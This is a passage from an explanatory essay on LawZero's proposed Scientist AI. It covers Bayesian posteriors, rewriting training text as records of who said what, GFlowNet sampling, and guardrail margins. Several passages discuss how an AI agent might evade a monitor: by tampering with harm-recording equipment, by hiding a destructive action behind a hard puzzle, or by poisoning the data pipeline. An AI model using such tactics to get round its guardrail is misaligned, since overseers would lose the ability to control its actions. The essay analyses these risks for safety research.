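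Statisticians call this *misspecification*. It can't be detected just by checking that the posterior probabilities add up to one, because they still do. With independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in *relative entropy*, which is the average log-likelihood a theory loses per observation compared with the truth. Suppose 30 percent of valves really fail, but the system's only theories are that 20 percent fail and that 50 percent fail. With equal priors, its forecast starts at 35 percent. After 100 valves, 30 of which fail, the 20 percent theory is more than 200 times as probable as the other. The system is now more confident, but its forecast is close to 20 percent, which is further from the true rate than where it started.

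Misspecification can also favour needless complexity. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) tested Bayesian inference on simple regression problems. The models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but the noise in the data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables. A broader class of models that allowed for varying noise could avoid this particular failure, and this is a good reason to admit programs of any length.

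Grünwald and van Ommen's own remedy was to make the data count for less. They raised the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, and chose η from the data:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*T*) P(*D* | *T*)^η

They found the results encouraging on their test problems. But learning more slowly can be less cautious. In the valve example, the prior favoured the more reassuring theory, so setting η = 0.5 changes the posteriors to 0.62 for theory A and 0.38 for theory B, and lowers the forecast from 0.304 to about 0.20. Slower learning would also change the target of training, and the 2026 safety argument relies on the ordinary posterior.

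### When mechanisms change

Bengio and colleagues also require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. They have in mind mechanisms like the laws of physics, which don't change from year to year. Higher-level rules are less stable. If the valve's manufacturer switches to a new seal material, the old relationship between age and failure no longer holds, although the underlying chemistry has not changed. A posterior concentrated on the old rule by years of records on the old seals would still yield confident predictions based on that rule.

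A better theory would include the seal material as a variable, or allow for occasional unannounced changes. It would take longer to describe, so it would start with a lower prior, and allowing for unannounced changes would make its forecasts less certain. The assumption is therefore weakest for the high-level theories that need little computation, which a system with limited computing power would use most.

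### When the prior decides the answer

The prior is meant to be broad and neutral, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that one way to achieve this is to favour theories with short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Theory B, for example, would be shorter in a programming language with a built-in function for ageing. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question, and acknowledged that it was still open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories. The choice can matter a great deal when data are scarce. With the same maintenance records, equal priors would raise the valve forecast from 0.304 to 0.43, while a prior of 0.95 for theory A would lower it to 0.13.

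More data usually reduces the influence of the prior, but only if the theories make different predictions about that data. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an example where they don't. Under one theory, a harm signal switches on when harm has occurred; under another, it switches on when the monitoring equipment has recorded harm. As long as the equipment works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probability remains the same as in the prior. Their predictions differ only when the equipment fails, perhaps because an AI agent has tampered with it, and that is when it matters most that a guardrail uses the right theory.

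## Telling what people say apart from what is true

Most of what a Scientist AI could learn about the world is in text, and people write for many reasons besides stating facts. A network trained to continue that text may pick up the writers' goals. Fornasiere and colleagues add that it also learns to repeat the writers' confident errors. Both problems come from treating text as a description of the world rather than a record of what people chose to say about it.

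Suppose a mayor keeps telling residents that the town's tap water is safe. A language model might give a 95 percent probability to the mayor saying so again on Friday, and that could be an excellent forecast even if the water is contaminated with lead. Asking the model to answer as a chemist may help, but it still predicts what a chemist would write. Developers also usually train models without labeling each document's source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that models then have to tell sources apart mostly by superficial features of style.

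Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a language model would start saying the Earth is flat if its training data repeated the claim often enough. When the interviewer objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories, Bengio agreed and said the stronger evidence concerns biases that most people share. Those are harder to correct because far less of the training text contradicts them.

### Rewriting the data

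LawZero's proposed remedy is contextualization, which Bengio called a "truthification pipeline" in a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. It splits each source into statements and reserves factual syntax for measurements, executed computations and proofs. It rewrites every other statement as a *communication act*, a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time.

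Here is how the pipeline might treat four sources about the town's water.

| Source | Rewritten record | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's press release | "The mayor stated in a press release on 4 May that the town's water is safe" | Communication act |
| Newspaper article about a laboratory test | "The newspaper reported on 6 May that a laboratory had found 22 micrograms of lead per litre" | Communication act |
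| The laboratory's own data file | "The instrument read 22 micrograms of lead per litre for sample 14 on 5 May" | Factual syntax |
| A program that averages the samples | "The program returned 19 for this file" | Factual syntax |

A figure in a newspaper may be correct, but the article is evidence only that the newspaper printed it. When it is unclear whether to record a statement as a fact or as a communication act, meaning that someone said it, the pipeline is supposed to record it as a communication act.

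Rewriting does not remove the Predictor's ability to imitate people. The Predictor could still estimate what the mayor will say next if someone asks in the form used for communication acts. This is one reason Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual queries.

### How the truth of a claim enters the calculation

If nearly all the records about the town are communication acts, a network could predict them well and still have little practice in judging the water itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "X is true" among its latent variables whenever a communication act asserts X. For a report *r* and the claim *x* that it makes, the calculation is

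P(*r*) = P(*x*) P(*r* | *x*) + P(not *x*) P(*r* | not *x*)

Suppose a news site investigates and has a 0.6 probability of reporting that the water is safe if it is, and 0.2 if it isn't. To predict the report, the network has to put some probability on the water being safe, even though no record gives the answer. If the site reports that the water is safe, the odds that it is safe triple. The mayor might have a 0.95 probability of saying the water is safe whether or not it is, so the mayor's statement leaves the odds unchanged. The Explainer can add other latent variables, such as the mayor's wish to avoid a panic.

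Bengio and colleagues also assume that facts like these will be central to the theories that best explain the data. They reason that reports usually have causes in the world, and that one fact can explain many reports at once. Suppose ten sites all report that the water is safe, and the prior odds that it is safe are even. A theory that treats the reports as unrelated gives each a probability of 0.4, and all ten together 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. A theory in which each site makes this report with probability 0.6 if the water is safe and 0.2 if it isn't gives all ten together 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.003. This is about 29 times as high, which would justify a description almost five bits longer under a prior that halves with each extra bit.

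However, any shared cause would have this advantage, including a shared mistake. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give 50 percent of the probability to the correct solution and 50 percent to all the errors that could have appeared, taken together. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent. When the errors all followed a consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave it 43.5 to 48.8 percent. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

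The models did favor the truth over one false rule of a different kind, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain. They had no source labels and no measurements that contradicted the false rules, so this is not a test of LawZero's design. But it does suggest that learning to predict text gives little protection against a consistent falsehood. To reject such a falsehood, a Scientist AI would need other evidence that contradicts it.

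### Ten reports or one

Records of who said what, and when, also leave out whether the sources investigated independently. In the example of the ten news sites, assume even prior odds and that each report favours the claim by 3 to 1. If the sites investigated independently, the odds multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. If one site investigated and nine copied its article, the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

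The contextualized records could correctly list ten sites, authors and dates whether the sites reported independently or influenced one another or shared a source. If the reports were not independent, a Predictor that multiplied their probabilities together would be far too confident. It needs the joint probability of all ten reports given the claim, which equals the product of their separate probabilities given the claim only when the reports are independent given the claim.

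Even a slight suspicion of copying matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that all ten articles come from one investigation. The odds that the water is safe become

(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 6

or 6 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. Copies always agree, whereas independent investigators often don't, so the agreement itself raises the probability of copying from 1 percent to about 57 percent. The exact figures depend on how often an honest site would report the claim. Assuming that everyone copies would be a mistake too, because it would throw away the evidence from sites that really did their own tests.

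In principle, the ideal posterior handles all this, since a causal model can include a link from one article to another. But the metadata that Bengio and colleagues require (source, venue and time) do not show who copied from whom, so the Predictor would have to infer this from clues such as shared wording.

Fornasiere and colleagues rely on this inference in their example of someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. They expect the system to learn more about the people making the claims with each new one, without necessarily becoming more likely to agree. That is reasonable if the system recognises that the posts come from one campaign or community. If it treated them as independent, and each favoured a flat Earth by only 1.01 to 1, a thousand posts would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by about 21,000.

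### Getting at what the system has inferred

Suppose somebody tampers with the sensor at a town's waterworks so that it always shows clean water. A powerful network might infer the tampering from other data, such as hospital admissions. The engineers want to use the network to find out whether the water is clean, so they train it on past examples that they labelled by looking at the sensor. The network could fit those labels equally well by reporting the actual state of the water or by predicting what an engineer looking at the sensor would say. The two methods give different answers only when the sensor misleads the engineers, and in those cases the engineers cannot supply the right label. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

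LawZero addresses this by naming the latent variables. In the usual version of the problem, whatever the network has inferred about the water is stored among its internal numbers, and nobody knows where. In a Scientist AI, the sentence "the town's water is clean" names a latent variable in the same language that describes the observations. A user can therefore use factual syntax to ask whether the water is clean, instead of asking what an engineer would say. LawZero expects the network to understand new sentences from parts it has learned elsewhere, as language models already do.

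Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem. A network might hold information that no sentence expresses, or that never appears in the Explainer's arguments. They argue that their safety theorem does not need a full solution, because a hidden goal could do serious harm only if it caused a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions.

Bengio also accepted in the November talk that the system might have learned something and still give an uncertain answer about it. He considers this tolerable in a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the answer is uncertain. Safety depends on confident answers being right, and he argues that they will be, given enough data and computing power, because every training example in factual syntax is true. For uncertain events such as future harm, he would ask whether the posterior probability lies within a given range, since that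 question has a definite answer. But all of this assumes that "true" keeps its intended meaning outside the training examples. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the possibility that the meanings of latent variables would drift.

### What "true" might come to mean

If a latent variable's meaning drifts away from "what is true", one likely replacement is "what experts agree on". Bengio's slides for an October 2025 talk, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, show the system learning the facts of human science and perhaps extending them to a larger set of true facts. This assumes that whatever human science accepts is true. Doctors once blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and diet, before researchers found that a bacterium causes many of them. A latent variable for "doctors accept that stress causes ulcers" would predict the medical textbooks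 of 1970 better than one for the truth about ulcers.

Examples from mathematics and computing can't teach a model the difference between what people say and what is true, because experts rarely disagree with a checked proof or the output of a program. Bengio and colleagues reply that a truth variable must fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and its own logical consequences as well as textbooks, and that a meaning that fits only some of these would make the data harder to explain. This defence is convincing for ulcers, where tissue samples can contradict the textbooks, but much weaker for history or psychology, where there may be little evidence besides other people's claims. Bengio and colleagues present these ideas as premises to test, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use factual syntax.

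Those are also the subjects in which factual syntax will be rarest. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system needs some verified facts to learn, but that their subject hardly matters. Theorems and program outputs are meant to teach the network factual syntax, which users can later apply to politics or psychology. If the network doesn't generalize the syntax to those subjects, he expects the system to give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be safe, but the network might instead apply the syntax badly and still be confident. The required truth variables let it practice on these subjects but don't supply the correct answers.

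Moral claims raise a different difficulty because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "torture is wrong" can be true at all. Bengio and colleagues avoid taking sides by having the system record only that somebody said it. But the Explainer must include a truth variable for every claim that somebody asserts, so the designers still have to decide whether a moral sentence asserts a claim. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value and do not promise that the system will find moral truths. LawZero suggests asking instead whether an action would violate a particular principle, which people would have to choose.

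A vague claim can have a definite answer once someone specifies what it means. "The water is safe" might mean that its lead content is below the legal limit, or that it will not harm an infant. If the first is 90 percent likely to be true and the second 20 percent, and both readings are equally plausible, the system should answer 55 percent. A user who sees only that number can't tell whether the evidence is weak or the question is unclear, so it would be better to ask about the legal limit directly.

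### Mistakes and attacks in the rewriting step

The pipeline can make two mistakes, and the more serious one is putting a false claim into factual syntax. The claim then becomes part of the dataset, where every statement has a posterior probability of exactly 1, so the system would have to explain away any later evidence against it. The other mistake, recording a real measurement as a communication act, loses some evidence.

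Some of LawZero's own examples are therefore a problem, because they do not follow the rule. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a statement for factual syntax, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are true, but neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a proof. Elsewhere, the 2026 paper treats scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them, so the system must infer whether they are true. This stricter policy seems better, because the evidence on smoking is strong enough to produce a very high probability without anyone fixing it at 1.

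Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors would probably make little difference. That may well be true of scattered errors, but the rewriting could also produce systematic ones. Bengio confirmed to the interviewer that the plan is to have existing language models label the data, with some human oversight. A bias that those models share could then enter the dataset as fact thousands of times. He also suggested that scientific observations might need a syntax of their own, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat.

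An attacker might try to cause such errors deliberately. Asked about this by an audience member after the November talk, Bengio replied that text of uncertain truth would stay in the form for communication acts, and that developers must secure the pipeline and check that a page really came from the site it names. These measures make it harder to pass off a lie as a measurement, but they don't stop an attacker from publishing the same lie on a hundred real websites, because all hundred records would be genuine. The 2026 paper does not analyze deliberate manipulation of the dataset.

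### The experiments so far

LawZero has published no experiment on training with contextualized data. The closest experiments by others add source labels to ordinary training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters learned faster when each document's web address was placed before its text. Scrambled addresses also worked, which suggests that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

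*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a document's topic or educational quality did not noticeably speed up training. Since information about sources helped training, these results make it more plausible that contextualization could be practical. But the models still learned to continue text, so the results do not show whether a network can learn to distinguish what a text claims from what is true.

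Evidence on whether models learn to discount unreliable sources is mixed. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) suggested that they may. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found little sign of this in a model fine-tuned on invented documents that supported false facts. The model adopted the facts to the same extent whether the documents were attributed to real people and institutions, fictional ones or nobody recognisable. Direct repetition of the facts and consistency between documents mattered more. Under ordinary training, naming the source was therefore not enough to make the model discount unreliable documents. LawZero is relying on its truth variables and new training objective to change that.

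Bengio described two planned tests to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception falls as training continues, without a loss of ability. The second test has already run into a problem, because LawZero found that most of the openly available models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, it would be hard to tell whether a lower score after training on contextualized data reflected a real loss of ability.

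## Computing the probabilities: sampling methods and their cost

A posterior over theories is easy to write down but impossible to calculate exactly for all but the smallest problems, because the denominator in Bayes' rule adds up prior times likelihood for every theory under consideration. The simplest kind of causal theory specifies only which variables directly affect which others. Researchers draw it as a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Five variables allow 29,281 such graphs, which a laptop can score in moments. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 130 years to score at a billion graphs per second. Twenty variables allow about 2.3 × 10⁷². A Scientist AI's theories are programs of any length, so there are infinitely many.

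Answering a question can be just as hard even when the correct theory is known. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave the example of wet grass. It is easy to calculate how likely rain is to wet the grass, but the chance that it rained, given that the grass is wet, depends on everything else that could have wet it, such as a sprinkler. An exact answer requires summing over every combination of the facts that the question leaves out, and 50 yes-or-no facts have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

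Statisticians therefore approximate the probabilities. *Monte Carlo* methods replace the sum with an average over random samples. The usual way to sample from a posterior is to run a Markov chain, which repeatedly makes a small change to a theory and tends to keep changes that raise the theory's score. If two good theories are very different and everything between them fits badly, the chain can stay near one for a very long time before reaching the other. *Variational* methods search a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. They are often faster, but the closest member may be a poor match, and common versions tend to settle on one good theory and give too little probability to the others.

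Both kinds of method usually start over with each question. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance. Developers train a network once on many questions, and it then answers a new one in a single pass. The Predictor uses amortized inference to estimate probabilities, and the Explainer uses it to generate statements worth considering. Bengio's group has developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, further than any of its other methods for amortized sampling.

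### How a GFlowNet samples theories

Suppose a grower's tomato plants are dying, and the possible explanations are a fungus, overwatering or both. Their scores (prior times likelihood) are 1, 2 and 5, which add up to 8, so their posterior probabilities are 12.5, 25 and 62.5 percent. A learner that maximises its reward would always return "both", because that earns the highest score. A GFlowNet is supposed to return each explanation with a frequency equal to its posterior probability.

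With only three explanations, it is easy to divide by 8. When there are too many to list, a GFlowNet builds each one step by step. Here the network starts with no causes, adds either fungus or overwatering, and then either stops or adds the other. The *forward policy*, P_F, gives the probability of each next step. Two routes lead to "both", and the *backward policy*, P_B, divides the credit between them by giving a probability to each possible previous step, in this case one half each.

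Training aims at a condition called *trajectory balance*, which Nikolay Malkin, Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2022. For every complete route τ that ends in an object *x*, it requires

Z · P_F(τ) = R(*x*) · P_B(τ | *x*)

R(*x*) is the object's score, Z is the sum of all the scores, and P_F(τ) and P_B(τ | *x*) are the products of the forward and backward step probabilities along the route. The backward probabilities of all the routes to *x* add up to one. Summing both sides of the equation over those routes therefore gives Z times the probability of producing *x* on the left and R(*x*) on the right. Dividing by Z shows that the network produces *x* with probability R(*x*)/Z, as intended.

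In the tomato example, a fully trained network adds fungus first with probability 0.4375 and then adds overwatering with probability 0.714, so it takes that route 31.25 percent of the time. The left side of the condition is 8 × 0.3125 = 2.5, and the right side is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

L(τ) = (log [Z · P_F(τ) / (R(*x*) · P_B(τ | *x*))])²

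It is zero when they are equal. Suppose an untrained network gives its two options equal probability at every step.

| Explanation | Score | Untrained GFlowNet | Trained GFlowNet | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Overwatering | 2 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Both | 5 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |

With Z set to 8, the untrained network's loss is 0.48 for fungus alone, zero for overwatering alone and 0.05 for each route to "both". Training would therefore mostly make the network less likely to stop at fungus.

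In real problems Z is unknown, because calculating it requires the same sum that made exact inference impossible. The network therefore has to learn an estimate of Z along with its policies. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) describes this as a significant obstacle in large problems, since training is inefficient while the estimate is poor.

*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) classes GFlowNets as general reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers have also proved that, with suitably defined rewards, GFlowNets aim at the same policy as a form of reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for varied choices. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a group of researchers a slide reading only "Reinforcement learning is evil," but he objects to rewards that depend on what happens in the world. The score of a theory depends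 only on a fixed prior and fixed data, so a GFlowNet trained on it can still satisfy consequence invariance. It would no longer do so if a developer replaced that score with users' ratings.

### From causal graphs to language models

Deleu and colleagues' 2022 work on causal graphs is the clearest test of whether a GFlowNet can reproduce a posterior. Their network started with a graph that had no arrows and added one arrow at a time, excluding any that would complete a loop. Each graph's score was its prior times the likelihood of the data. With five variables, there were 29,281 possible graphs, few enough for the researchers to score them all and calculate the exact probabilities, which the network's probabilities matched closely.

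With 20 variables, the researchers had no exact posterior to compare against, so they measured how closely the sampled graphs resembled the graph that had generated the data. The GFlowNet compared well with Markov chain and variational methods. This test is weaker because many graphs may fit a limited dataset, and a correct posterior should then spread its probability over all of them. They also applied the method to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells.

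Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024). They treated the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable. A chain scores well if the original model is likely to generate it after the question and the correct answer after the chain. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to sample chains in proportion to this score.

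In one task, the model classified sentences about films as subjective or objective. With 20 labelled examples, sampling reasoning chains gave about 81 percent accuracy, against 69 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. With 50, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at about 90 percent to 88, so sampling helped most when labels were scarce. The accuracy figures don't show how closely the samples matched the posterior, and there are far too many possible chains to list to check this directly.

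Researchers have since applied GFlowNets to many other tasks. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists work from 2025 on mathematical reasoning, faster training of reasoning models and the search for varied prompts that make a model misbehave. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists applications outside language, including molecule design and the reconstruction of evolutionary trees.

The largest runs so far come from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, a Microsoft study of how to make the method work on large language models. A language model writes from left to right, so only one route leads to each text and the backward probability is always 1. The loss for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* becomes

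(log Z(*x*) + log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)] − β*r*(*x*, *y*))²

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward for the answer, and β sets how much the reward counts.

An earlier method, FlowRL, used a small extra network to estimate Z. When Liu and colleagues replaced that network's output with random numbers, average accuracy rose from 35.61 to 36.19 percent, so the estimate had contributed nothing useful. Estimating Z this way also made training unstable. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient, which determines how far training adjusts the network, exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps. The Microsoft researchers instead estimated Z from the group of answers that training already samples for each prompt. Their version trained stably on models of up to 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this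 way reached a rating of 2048 on the programming contest site Codeforces, 144 points above its FlowRL counterpart.

These results make it much more plausible that GFlowNet training can run at large scale. They are less informative about whether it can produce a good posterior over theories. Training rewarded solving problems, and benchmarks that count correct answers don't measure how often a model produces each kind of answer. Liu and colleagues also caution that their analysis identifies the target distribution but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

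Even with perfect training, a Scientist AI would have a further problem, because the target distribution includes any agendas the original language model picked up from human writers. The target is proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*), which has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward term in place of the likelihood.

Ordinary language models may also need less special training to do Bayesian calculations than the proposal suggests. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models on a version of the game Twenty Questions and on a simulated protein problem. Without reasoning, the models violated Bayes' rule, which hurt their performance. With reasoning, they came very close to the exact posterior when a formula gives it, and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. When allowed to run code, they could also approximate posteriors that have no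 such formula, and they identified those cases without a hint. A developer can thus get good posteriors for a well-defined problem from an existing agentic model with a code interpreter. LawZero wants a separate system because it doesn't trust such a model to report its results honestly, and because most questions about the world don't have a specified prior and likelihood.

### Training by removing contradictions

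For the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues describe a training process that works by removing inconsistencies between probabilities. The idea comes from Oliver Richardson, a co-author of the main Scientist AI papers, who set it out in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022) and in his doctoral thesis. The design no longer requires any component to write out whole theories, and it does not depend on GFlowNets.

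A probabilistic dependency graph is a collection of probability statements about some variables, each weighted by how much confidence it deserves. Unlike the parts of an ordinary causal model, the statements may contradict one another. The graph's inconsistency is the smallest disagreement, measured by relative entropy, that any single joint distribution can have with all the statements taken together.

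In the earlier valve example, the Predictor gave a probability of 0.6 that age had weakened the seal, a 0.5 chance of failure if it had and a 0.01 chance if it hadn't. These imply a 0.304 chance of failure. Suppose the Predictor answers 0.2 when asked directly whether the valve will fail. With equal weights, the best compromise puts the chance of failure at about 0.25 and leaves an inconsistency of about 0.015. Training would adjust the network to reduce the inconsistency, either by raising the direct answer or by changing the other three.

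Richardson showed that many standard training losses are special cases of a measure of inconsistency. If a model gives probability *p* to something that turns out to be true, the inconsistency between the model and the observation is −log *p*, which is the usual log loss. The same measure can therefore assess both how well the Predictor fits the data and how consistent its answers are with each other.

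Consistency alone would not make the Predictor accurate, since a set of false beliefs can be consistent. The prior and the data have to stay fixed, so that only the Predictor's answers can change. Checks on small groups of statements can also miss a contradiction in the full set. For example, the Predictor might be certain that yes-or-no statements A and B have different answers, that B and C do, and that A and C do. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot, because there are only two possible answers. Training on a vast set of statements would have to sample groups of them, and might miss some of the remaining contradictions.

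Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to have the Bayesian posterior as its only minimum, but do not settle on a formula for the objective. They list approximating the posterior efficiently as future work.

### How hard approximation can get

Approximate inference is also hard in the worst case. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating probabilities in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, meaning that a method that was fast in all cases could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other hard problems.

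Even a rough estimate of a conditional probability can be hard to compute. Suppose a logical formula has *n* true-or-false variables, each set by a fair coin flip, and a switch comes on with probability 1/4ⁿ. We want the probability that the formula came out true, given that it came out true or the switch was on. If no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the answer is 0. If at least one of the 2ⁿ settings does, the answer is at least 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is more than 0.99999 for 20 variables. Any method that always gets within 0.49 of the right probability could therefore tell whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

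Some limits on how fast inference can be have recently lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag relied on it in 2010 to argue that exact inference can be fast only in networks with a nearly tree-like structure. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a proof that was verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

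The refutation does not make inference practical. NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and no one yet knows whether NP-hard problems have fast solutions. A method can also take less than exponential time and still be far too slow to use. For example, a running time of 2 to the power *n*/log₂ *n* grows more slowly than any true exponential, but with a million variables it is roughly 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

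Worst-case results don't rule out good approximations on most questions people ask, and scientists reason about the world without solving every logic puzzle. These results matter more for a guardrail, because someone may deliberately choose difficult questions. An agent could submit a program that deletes a company's records only if its input solves a hard puzzle. To estimate the chance of harm, the guardrail would then have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

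### The theories that training never finds

A network can also fail on an easier problem because its training missed an important theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter. Each position represents a theory, and its altitude represents the theory's probability. Explorers can measure a spot's altitude only by going there. They can guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but they can't be sure they have found every peak without visiting every spot.

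In the tomato example, a GFlowNet can miss the most probable explanation without its own samples revealing the mistake. Suppose it always stops after one cause, returning fungus a third of the time and overwatering the other two thirds. If it has learned an estimate of 3 for Z, its loss is exactly zero on every route it takes, yet it never returns "both", which has 62.5 percent of the posterior.

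GFlowNets can partly remedy this because they can train on routes that another procedure chose, including deliberate searches of neglected areas. Bengio and colleagues also suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates. This would prevent it from overlooking anything scientists have already proposed, but it wouldn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

The same difficulty arises with the Explainer in the 2026 design. If a hidden fault makes an action dangerous and no line of argument mentions the fault, averaging over more arguments still won't account for it. The Predictor's direct answer would have to reflect the danger without help from the arguments.

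### What training would cost

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as an ordinary model of the same size. Whether it does depends partly on how much compute contextualization takes, and LawZero has published no figure for this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. A language model that reads the whole corpus and writes a version of the same length would therefore use roughly four operations per parameter for each original token.

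Rewriting the text with a model as large as the one being trained would add about two thirds to the training compute. A model a tenth of that size would add about 7 percent. The added sources, places and dates would lengthen the text and raise both figures, though developers could reuse the finished dataset. A small rewriter would therefore need relatively little compute, but it would probably make more of the labelling mistakes that would harm the design most.

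Latent variables require further computation. To predict a report by summing over whether its claim is true, the Predictor needs three probabilities instead of one: that of the claim, that of the report if the claim is true, and that of the report if the claim is false. Every other statement from the Explainer adds more. These calculations might improve the model enough to justify the extra computation, but only an experiment could show whether they do.

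A company that kept its existing agent and added a Scientist AI as a monitor would also pay for two models. When the interviewer from 80,000 Hours suggested that two equally capable models would double the computing cost, Bengio agreed this was roughly right. He also said that a guardrail could work with less computing because it specialises in predicting harm.

Starting with an existing language model would save the most computation, but the safety argument rules this out. Bengio and colleagues state that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that random starting weights are appealing because such a network has neither intelligence nor coherent goals. The safety theorem also measures how rare dangerous Predictors are among randomly initialised networks, and a language model that has already learned to imitate people is a very different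 starting point.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fine-tuned model would probably be safe enough to be useful, even without the mathematical guarantees. He hopes that LawZero's planned tests on fine-tuned and small models will persuade others to spend the billions of dollars needed to train a full-scale model from scratch.

The existing evidence on scale comes from adapting pretrained language models, which takes less compute than training from scratch. Hu and colleagues and the Microsoft team both did this. Liu and colleagues point out that such a model needs only modest changes, usually over a few hundred updates. Deleu and colleagues trained from scratch, but on graphs of at most a few dozen variables. No published experiment has trained a Predictor from scratch on a broad body of text and measured how its errors shrink as it grows.

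Such an experiment would be harder to interpret than the equivalent for a language model. Developers can measure how well language models of different sizes predict held-out text, then use the results to forecast how much a larger model would improve. Nobody can calculate the ideal posterior for a broad set of questions, so researchers would have to compare estimates with exact posteriors on small problems and test them indirectly on large ones.

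### Safety margins and their price

Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will make errors, and propose handling them with safety margins and abstention. If its answers are within δ of the ideal posterior, an answer at least δ inside an acceptable range guarantees that the posterior is also in that range. Suppose a company wants to allow only actions with less than a 1 percent chance of serious harm, and the Predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points. The guardrail should allow an action only if the Predictor's estimate of that chance is below 0.6 percent.

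This reply is sound within limits, but it means the guardrail blocks some acceptable actions. An action whose true posterior risk is 0.5 percent might receive an estimate of 0.8 percent and fail the test. More computing power would reduce δ, so the guardrail would block fewer of these actions. If the error could be as large as 1 percentage point, the guardrail would have to block everything, because no estimate can be more than 1 point below a 1 percent threshold. For a catastrophe, people might set the threshold at one in a million, and the error would then have to be smaller than that.

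Estimating small risks by sampling takes an especially large number of samples. Suppose an action is harmful only if some condition holds, and the condition has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A system that randomly samples whether the condition is true 1,000 times has about a 99 percent chance of never drawing "true". It could avoid this by considering both cases and weighting each by its exact probability, but only if the Explainer had identified the condition as important.

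When the system abstains, a scientist using it gets no answer, most likely on the difficult questions where help would be most useful. A company faces delays and may be tempted to shrink the margin, since competitors with a less cautious monitor would not face the same delays.

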